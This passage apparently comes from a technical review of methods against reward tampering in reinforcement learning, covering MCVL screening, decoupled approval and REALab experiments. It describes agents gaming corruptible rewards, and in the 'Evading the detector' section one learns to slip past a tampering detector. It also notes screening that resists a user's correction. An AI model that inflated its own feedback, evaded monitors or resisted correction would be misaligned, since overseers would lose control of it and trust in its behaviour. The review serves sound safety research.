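MCVL accepts ties, so it may not keep button presses out of the buffer when pressing doesn't lower the score, which is 2.71 either way. Once the inflated rewards enter the buffer, the reward model trains on them too, so later checks would use a model that has started to predict them.

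### The 2ε guarantee

MCVL's decisions are only as good as its estimates. Suppose its score for each forecast policy is within $\varepsilon$ of that policy's true return under the intended reward function. Opryshko and colleagues prove that MCVL then rejects any transition that would lower the intended return by more than $2\varepsilon$, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than $2\varepsilon$. Let $J^+$ and $J^0$ be the intended returns of the policies trained with and without the transition, and $\hat J^+$ and $\hat J^0$ their scores. Acceptance means that $\hat J^+ \ge \hat J^0$, so

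$$J^+ \;\ge\; \hat J^+ - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat J^0 - \varepsilon \;\ge\; J^0 - 2\varepsilon$$

The factor of 2 covers the worst case, in which one score is too high by $\varepsilon$ and the other too low by the same amount. For the button, the intended returns of 1.71 and 2.71 differ by 1, so rejection is guaranteed if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5.

If the runs follow the environment's true dynamics and there are enough of them to average out chance, the error satisfies

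$$\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n\,\varepsilon_Q$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_Q$ are the largest errors of the reward model and the Q-values. The usual gridworld settings were $\gamma = 0.95$ and $n = 30$, which give $15.7\,\varepsilon_R + 0.21\,\varepsilon_Q$. With perfect Q-values and a reward model that is off by up to 0.05, the guarantee would still allow MCVL to accept a transition that costs 1.57 in intended return. The actual margin is probably smaller. MCVL scores both policies with the same estimates from the same starting states, so many of the errors cancel in the comparison.

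The guarantee applies to one decision at a time. A thousand accepted transitions could each cause a loss of up to $2\varepsilon$, and the proof sets no limit on the total. The reward model is also likely to be least accurate in the states that follow tampering, because the initial data don't include them.

### Results on seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four gridworlds and on three simulated robots with continuous movements. Some of the tasks involve tampering with the reward function or its inputs, while Absent Supervisor is closer to exploiting a badly written reward function.

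| Task | Intended objective | What raises the observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upward | A cell pays 5 each time, but using it repeatedly moves the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a punishment cell | The cell carries no penalty when the supervisor is absent, which is half the time |
| Tomato Watering | Water tomatoes | A bucket makes every tomato look watered |
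| Rocks and Diamonds | Deliver diamonds and not rocks | A switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | Reach a target with little effort | Keeping the arm's tip in a small area for 15 steps pays 50 once |
| Ant (walking robot) | Walk forward | Hard impacts at speed trigger a bonus of 10 times the contact force |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | Run forward | Running fast with a low front end triggers a sensor bonus |

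The gridworld agents used DDQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, and the robots used TD3, which learns Q-values together with a policy for continuous actions. Each experiment used 10 random seeds. The researchers compared MCVL with the same learners without screening, with an "Oracle" trained on the true reward, and with a policy that stopped learning after the initial training.

The unscreened learners adopted the exploits. MCVL ended up close to the Oracle on all seven tasks without ever receiving the true reward, and it reached strong performance sooner in three of the gridworlds. Its average on HalfCheetah was slightly below the Oracle's, but within the 95% confidence interval. The policy that stopped learning did much worse than MCVL on the robot tasks, so MCVL's success there didn't come from a failure to learn anything new.

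A variant of Box Moving tested whether MCVL rejects every unexpected reward. The bonus of 5 was now on the top cell, where collecting it didn't interfere with moving the box up. MCVL rejected no transitions and learned the best policy. In the main version of the task, a simpler filter that discarded every transition with an unexpected reward didn't learn the best policy, because it also discarded useful experience.

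Opryshko and colleagues also examined the common alternative of penalizing a policy for straying from a known safe one. They tested whether the Oracle's policy would score above both the safe policy and the exploiting one at any penalty strength. In Rocks and Diamonds, no strength achieved this for any seed. In Absent Supervisor, a suitable strength existed for 40% to 100% of seeds, depending on how they set up the comparison. A penalty strong enough to rule out the exploit often ruled out the Oracle's improvements too. The comparison ranked already trained policies, so it doesn't show how well a learner trained with the penalty would do.

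Screening slowed training on the robot tasks by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2. A Reacher run took 135 minutes instead of 75, and a HalfCheetah run took 272 instead of 65. The slowdown depends mainly on how often a surprising reward triggers a check. On these tasks, each check involved 20,000 extra updates across the two copies, in networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. The same number of updates per check would take far more compute for a large language model.

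### Why the check has to look ahead

A version of MCVL that used less compute compared the policies before and after each update, and it did not reliably prevent tampering. One update barely changes what the agent does, so the two policies score almost the same. The policy changes only after the Q-values become higher for the new behavior. By then the learner has trained both its Q-values and its reward model on inflated rewards, so the estimates that should detect the tampering already assign it a high value.

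In the button example, one-step Q-learning with a step size of 0.1 preferred pressing only after ten presses, so a check after each update would find no change in the preferred action for the first nine. By the tenth press, the reward model would have trained on many rewards of 10 for work after a press and would predict close to 10. MCVL instead forecasts where the first inflated reward would lead, while the reward model still predicts 1.

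Short forecasts had a milder form of the same problem. In Box Moving, they let some harmful transitions through, so the agent still learned the exploit, but more slowly. Longer forecasts fixed this.

Punishing the agent for rejected transitions also worked less well than discarding them. When the learner kept each rejected transition in its buffer with a large negative reward, the forecast copies learned to avoid the exploit too. A new tampered transition then no longer led them to adopt it, which made the check less reliable.

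### A frozen copy of the reward function

The most informative comparison removed the screening. The learner accepted every transition but calculated its updates with a reward model frozen after the initial training, in effect relabeling all later experience with a learned copy of the earlier reward function. This learner matched the Oracle on five of the seven tasks: Box Moving, Rocks and Diamonds, and all three robots. It could therefore avoid most of these exploits without forecasts, as long as its updates used a reward model learned before the exploit.

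The frozen reward model failed in Absent Supervisor, where 9 of 10 runs did worse than the worst Oracle run. Its observed reward was also low, which suggests that the model was wrong about parts of the task. It failed in Tomato Watering too, but the comparison there isn't fair because MCVL's screening used extra information. Absent Supervisor is therefore the only task with clear evidence that screening improves on a frozen reward model.

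Freezing the reward model protects it from inflated rewards, but the learner can still exploit the model's mistakes. In one Ant run, the policy found behavior whose predicted return was far above anything achievable, while its actual performance collapsed. The agent didn't have to tamper with anything, because the error was in the reward model itself. A frozen model also can't learn about legitimate sources of reward that were missing from its starting data, whereas MCVL's model continues to train on accepted transitions.

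### What screening still depends on

MCVL needs starting data without tampering. With no initial training, it exploited Box Moving just as its base learner did. After 300 training steps in a version without the bonus cell, all 10 runs avoided the exploit, although most had not yet learned the best policy for that version. The researchers also built versions of the other gridworlds without the exploit. The robots could start with random movements in the full environment, because these rarely trigger the bonuses.

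The starting data also have to resemble the later environment. In Absent Supervisor, detection became less consistent when the researchers increased the number of supervisors from 1 to 10, a purely visual change. Detection also became less reliable when they removed two walls after the initial training.

The learner inside MCVL remains model-free, but the check around it needs a transition model to forecast what each policy would do. The main experiments used the environment's true dynamics as that model. This is harmless in a simulator, but outside one it could mean carrying out the tampering in order to evaluate it. A learned transition model worked as well as the true dynamics in Box Moving, the only task where one was tried.

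In Tomato Watering, MCVL worked only with a transition model that tracked which tomatoes were really watered, even when the agent had the bucket on its head. The base learner had no such information. MCVL can use accurate information about the world, but someone had to supply it, and a designer who has that information could also calculate the reward from it.

MCVL can't reject an exploit that already scores highly under its own estimates. Opryshko and colleagues give the boat race as an example, since a reward model that assigns high reward to hitting the blocks would also score circling highly. An exploit can also avoid triggering the check if it inflates each reward by less than the threshold. The reward model then trains on the slightly higher rewards, so inflation that grows in small enough steps might never trigger a check.

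The same reliance on current estimates can make MCVL resist correction. Suppose the starting data contain rewards for rocks and penalties for diamonds. When the user later corrects this, the learner will receive an unexpected reward for a diamond. A copy that learns from this transition will start delivering diamonds, the fixed estimates will score this below delivering rocks, and MCVL will discard the transition. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that poorly calibrated starting estimates can entrench bad preferences. To correct such a learner, a designer would have to bypass the screening or retrain the reward model directly.

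## Separating the action that is scored from the action that is taken

Relabeling and screening both keep inflated rewards out of the update. Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, allows corrupted feedback into the update but applies it to an action drawn separately from the one the agent took. It therefore directly tests the credit-assignment explanation. If tampering grows because inflated feedback is credited to the tampering action, then spreading the inflation evenly over all actions should stop the growth, even though the feedback is just as corruptible.

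### Asking about an action

Kumar and colleagues introduced the formal setting, the corrupt-feedback Markov decision process, together with REALab. At each step, the agent takes an action $a$ in state $s$ and also sends the supervisor a query $k$. The supervisor's true answer is $\delta(s,k)$. The agent reads the answer only after its action has led to the next state $s'$, and that state can corrupt it:

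$$\tilde d = c\big(s',\,k,\,\delta(s,k)\big)$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the query is the action taken and the answer is its reward.

With approval feedback, each query is about an action, and the supervisor rates how much they would like the agent to take it in the current state. As in the earlier threshold rule for Q-learning, the rating already covers later consequences, so the learner uses $\gamma = 0$.

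No method can learn under every kind of corruption. If every state replaced the answer with the same constant, for instance, the agent would learn nothing about what the supervisor wants. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that corruption is additive and independent of the query:

$$c(s',k,d) = d + c_{s'}$$

The amount $c_{s'}$ can depend on the state the agent reaches, and therefore on the action it took, but not on the action it asked to have rated. A button that adds 9 points to every rating would meet this condition.

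An agent could also avoid corruption by describing each action to the supervisor and waiting for a rating before acting, so that the action could not affect its own rating. But the supervisor would then have to answer before every step, whereas decoupled approval lets the supervisor answer later.

In the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI alignment research, Rohin Shah gives the example of a personal assistant that trains on satisfaction ratings stored in a file. If the assistant asks about rewriting the file, the supervisor only has to notice that this doesn't help the user, and doesn't have to recognize it as tampering or penalize it.

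### Why the corruption cancels

The policy-gradient version makes two independent draws from the current policy. It takes the action $a$, asks about the action $k$, and then updates the probability of $k$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\tilde d\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

Setting $k = a$ turns this back into an ordinary policy gradient trained on approval. The proof that separate draws remove the corruption takes four lines:

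$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde d\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]
&= \mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[c_{s'}\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big] \\
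&= \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The first line applies the assumption about corruption, and the second splits the average of the sum in two. The third line holds because $k$ and $a$ are drawn independently and the next state depends on $a$ and not on $k$, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. In the last line, the average gradient of the log-probability is zero, as in the proof for baselines. Since $k$ and $a$ come from the same policy, the result equals the ordinary update with uncorrupted approval. If the agent asked about the action it took, the third line would fail, and the leftover term would push the policy toward states with more inflation.

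To apply this to the button, suppose the supervisor rates working at 2.71 and pressing at 1.71, their returns under the original reward function, and a press adds 9 to the rating that arrives in the same step. For an agent that presses 1% of the time, the possible updates per unit of step size are:

| Taken | Asked about | How often | Observed rating | Change in log-odds of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
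| Press | Press | 0.0001 | 10.71 | 10.71 × 0.99 = +10.603 |
| Press | Work | 0.0099 | 11.71 | 11.71 × (−0.01) = −0.117 |
| Work | Press | 0.0099 | 1.71 | 1.71 × 0.99 = +1.693 |
| Work | Work | 0.9801 | 2.71 | 2.71 × (−0.01) = −0.027 |
| Average | | | | −0.0099 |

REINFORCE had the same average, −0.0099, when it used the original function's returns. An agent scored on the action it took would have an average of +0.079 and would learn to press.

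The corruption cancels only on average. About once in 10,000 steps, the agent both presses and asks about pressing. With a step size of 0.1, that update raises the pressing rate from 1% to 2.8%, though the other updates outweigh it over time. The proof also covers only the average direction of a step, and Uesato and colleagues could not prove that learning with neural networks converges to the policy the supervisor prefers.

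Decoupled policy gradient was tested on 1,000 randomly generated environments with 10 states and 4 actions each, where the corruption was larger in scale than the rewards. A run counted as a success if the agent earned more than 80% of the true return of the agent that supplied the approval. Decoupled policy gradient succeeded in all 1,000 environments, while the version that asked for approval of the action it took succeeded in 35%.

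### The Unlock Door experiment

REALab is a 3D environment that the agent sees from a first-person view. The distance between two movable blocks stores the feedback. In the main task, Unlock Door, small apples worth 1 point each lie in a large room, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a locked door. Standing on a sensor opens the door, and taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent does best by collecting the small apples first.

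Uesato and colleagues compared the feedback written to the blocks with the feedback the agent read from them. They counted an episode as tampered if the two ever differed by more than 10. The approval included no penalty for tampering and came from a network that had learned the task from rewards the agent couldn't corrupt. The approval agents trained for roughly 100 million steps. The results below are averages over 5,000 episodes after training, with two random seeds for most agents and three for the standard learner, and return is measured in true reward.

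| Agent | Feedback | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard learner | Corruptible reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard learner with tampering detector | Corruptible reward, with a penalty | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval Q-learning | Approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | Approval of a separate query | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradient | Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
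| Decoupled policy gradient | Approval of a separate query | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard learner outside the blocks' reach | Incorruptible reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled policy gradient tampered at the same rate, even though its feedback passed through the blocks.

The two policy-gradient agents with approval differed only in whether they asked about the action they took, so the drop in tampering from 18% to 6% is good evidence for the credit-assignment explanation. There were only two seeds, but tampering rates for these agents varied by less than 3 points between them. The 0.3 difference in return is too small to interpret.

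The larger drop, from 78% for the standard learner to 18% or 26%, is harder to attribute. Those agents had a one-step horizon, but they also learned from a network that could already do the task, which is a much richer signal than apples.

Uesato and colleagues also tried imitation learning, in which the feedback is the number of the action a demonstrator would take. It worked well when the agent couldn't corrupt the feedback. With feedback stored in the blocks, one version earned about half its earlier return and the other about a quarter. A constant shift can turn one action's number into another's, although it doesn't change which action has the highest approval.

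### Tampering along the way

The blocks are like the bucket in the tomato task for an agent that has a one-step horizon and asks for a rating of the action it takes. Moving a block that is within reach can inflate the rating of that move, but the steps that lead to the block get no credit for the inflation.

In Unlock Door, approval Q-learning collected apples until its route brought it near a block, threw or carried the block to inflate its feedback, and then returned to the apples. How well a short horizon prevents tampering by itself therefore depends on the task. It could be enough if every opportunity to tamper lies far from the route the supervisor approves of.

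Decoupling removes the reinforcement that comes from corruption, but an agent will still learn to tamper if the supervisor's true ratings favor actions that involve tampering. Uesato and colleagues tested approval agents in a task called Seek-Avoid, where the agent gathers some objects and avoids others. When approval came from a network that had been penalized for tampering, all the approval agents tampered in only 1–3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for the standard learner. The approval agents tampered often when the network had not been penalized.

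A short horizon also protects less when each action includes more behavior. Uesato and colleagues expect real supervisors to rate high-level actions, such as an instruction to a lower-level controller, because people can't easily judge individual motor commands. One such action could include both walking to the block and moving it. A short horizon would then give no protection, though decoupling still could.

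### Evading the detector

The learned detector seemed accurate before the agent trained against it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on labeled examples of tampering and ordinary behavior. They penalized the agent in proportion to the predicted probability of tampering and ended the episode if it exceeded 0.5. The detector caught every episode with tampering from a standard learner excluded from its training. It also reduced accidental tampering from 6% to 2% in the agent with incorruptible reward.

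When the reward was corruptible, the agent eventually learned to get past the detector by spinning between the two blocks and moving each a little at a time, whereas the standard learner moved one block into place. The agent tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Its overall tampering rate of 84% isn't clearly worse than the standard learner's 78%, since standard learners varied by 20 points between seeds.

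A penalty for detected tampering lowers the return only for the forms that the detector recognizes. When the agent happens to try any other form, the return stays inflated, and the update credits the tampering and reinforces it. The detector is therefore sufficient only if it recognizes every form of tampering that the agent will try.

Cheating was much easier to detect in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, where an exact comparison with the original files revealed any cheating. Their penalties also carried over to new tasks. Raising the penalty reduced the cheating rate from 38% to 15% on a standard set of programming problems, and from 14% to 3% on another set.

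Uesato and colleagues recommend combining a detector with decoupled approval, so that a penalty discourages the tampering the detector catches and the update doesn't reinforce the tampering it misses. A designer could also leave the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to deploy the agent, because an agent can't learn to evade a detector that never affects its updates.

### When independent draws become correlated

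Q-learning needs an additional correction. The decoupled version updates the value of the action it asked about:

$$Q(s,k) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,k) + \alpha\,\tilde d$$

Uesato and colleagues found that with an ordinary step size, this update can still teach an agent to tamper. Their example has two actions, which can stand for working and pressing. The supervisor's approval is 1 for working and 0 for pressing, and pressing adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives.

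Suppose the agent takes its preferred action 95% of the time and chooses its queries in the same way, but independently. Suppose also that it prefers pressing for half of its training and working for the other half. The average ratings it observes are then:

| Period | Asked about work | Asked about press |
|---|---|---|
| Agent prefers pressing | 1 + 9.5 = 10.5 | 0 + 9.5 = 9.5 |
| Agent prefers working | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
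| Both periods together | 1.95 | 9.05 |

Working has the higher average in each period, by the true difference of 1. Over both periods, pressing has a much higher average, because the agent asks about pressing mostly in the period when it also presses. For any given policy, the action taken and the action asked about are drawn independently. But the policy influences both and changes during training, so they are correlated over the whole run, which Uesato and colleagues call confounding.

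A learner that updates its values step by step runs into this problem repeatedly. Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the value of working has just risen to match the value of pressing at 9.5, so the agent switches to working. The inflation mostly disappears. Because the agent then asks mainly about working, the value of working falls by an average of 0.95 × 0.1 × 8 = 0.76 in the next step, while the value of pressing falls by an average of only 0.05 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.045. Pressing then has the higher value again, and the value of working takes more than 100 steps to catch up because the agent now rarely asks about working.

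The correction, called importance weighting, divides the step size by the probability of asking the query:

$$\alpha = \frac{\alpha_0}{M(s)\,\pi_K(k \mid s)}$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is a constant, $M(s)$ is the number of visits to the state, and $\pi_K$ is the rule for choosing queries. The agent makes larger updates to the actions it rarely asks about, so both values move at the same average rate. If that rate is 0.04 in the situation above, the value of working falls by 0.32 and the value of pressing by 0.36, which leaves working with the higher value. Policy gradient needs no such correction because the gradient of $\log \pi$ already divides the gradient of $\pi$ by $\pi$.

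With the weighting, Uesato and colleagues prove that the difference between two actions' learned values converges to the difference in their true approval. The proof covers learners that store a separate value for each state and action. The researchers also ran each method 100 times from random starting values and counted the runs in which the agent favored the desired action on more than 80% of steps:

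| Method | Runs favoring the desired action |
|---|---|
| Decoupled Q-learning with weighting | 98% |
| Decoupled Q-learning without weighting | 15% |
| Approval Q-learning | 0% |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 95% |
| Approval policy gradient | 0% |

Decoupled policy gradient failed when its starting values favored pressing so strongly that it never explored enough to learn. Without weighting, decoupled Q-learning often succeeded if its starting values favored working, because then it seldom pressed and the correlation stayed weak.

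In Unlock Door, decoupled Q-learning had a tampering rate of 12% with the weighting and 19% without it, compared with 6% for decoupled policy gradient. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction may work less well in neural networks, where updating one value also changes others.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* reports a similar correlation in Q-learning with a one-step horizon. In its test, cooperating lowers the present reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point, so an agent that counts only the present reward should defect. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so cooperation tended to coincide with the reward for cooperating one step earlier. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that a learner ignores the later effects of its actions.

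### Corruption that depends on the query

Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings, and it doesn't hold exactly in REALab either. When it fails, the effect depends on the kind of corruption.

If a press replaces the rating with 10, whatever the agent asked about, the updates from steps with a press average to zero, because 10 multiplies a gradient that averages to zero. The updates from the remaining steps still favor working. An agent that presses 1% of the time would learn 1% more slowly, but the updates would not strengthen pressing.

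The harder case is an action that raises only its own rating, which Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing. If a press adds 9 to the ratings of pressing and nothing to those of working, the corruption matters only when the agent both presses and asks about pressing. With a true difference of 1 in favor of working and a pressing rate of $p$, the average update to the log-odds of pressing is

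$$p(1-p)\,(9p - 1)$$

This is negative as long as the agent presses less than one time in nine. Above that rate, pressing reinforces itself. If the agent asked for feedback on the action it took, the same button would reinforce pressing however often the agent pressed it, so decoupling still helps when tampering is rare. Uesato and colleagues suspected that a weaker guarantee of this kind might be provable.

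Human preference data can contain this kind of influence. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a language model to give better answers when it used the word "AI" than when it didn't. Another model judged the answers by their quality and, between similar answers, preferred the one without the word 79.4% of the time. But a reward model trained on those judgments favored answers with the word in 76.9% of comparisons, and PPO raised the share of answers containing it from 19.4% to 100%. Hahm and colleagues did not test decoupling, but it would probably not help, because the answer earns its rating through its quality, and the reward model then learns to associate that rating with the word.

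Farquhar and colleagues tested a scheme that they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, and the loan decision was then based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that using nationality would improve the decisions. To rate each rewrite, they had a frozen model make the decision and used the resulting score as approval. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites, which changed the frozen model's decisions. The agent's own later choices did not affect the rating, but the rewrite still did, because the frozen model acted on it. In decoupled approval, the supervisor judges the queried action without anyone carrying it out.

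Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, scores the action that the agent takes, so it can still reinforce tampering that raises the reward within a single step. Requesting feedback on a separate action addresses that case, at least when the corruption doesn't depend on which action is queried.

### Obtaining the approval

All of these results depend on accurate approval, which in the experiments came from a network trained on incorruptible rewards. A designer with such rewards would have little need for decoupled approval. Outside a simulator, people would have to supply the ratings, and decoupling makes their task harder because they must judge actions whose results they never see.

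Heath tested learned approval in Camera Dropbox, using MONA rather than decoupled approval. The best agent trained with a learned and calibrated judge never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. The low figure may mostly reflect short training, since this agent trained for 1,536 steps and the published agents trained for about a million.

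The amount of human feedback required is another obstacle. A person answering one query per second without a break would need more than three years to answer 100 million. Uesato and colleagues studied only what their agents eventually learn and did not try to reduce the feedback needed. They point to other approval-based methods with which agents learned the Atari game Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

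The method also acts only after a press, so the agent may still press the button while exploring. If a press permanently adds a constant to every rating, the constant cancels and learning continues, but learning stops if the press permanently replaces every rating with a constant. In REALab, resetting the blocks between episodes undid any damage. Shah notes that leaving tampering unreinforced doesn't help when even one act is unacceptable, such as rewriting the program that calculates the reward, but adds that a future system that reasons about its actions in advance might never tamper if it had no incentive to.
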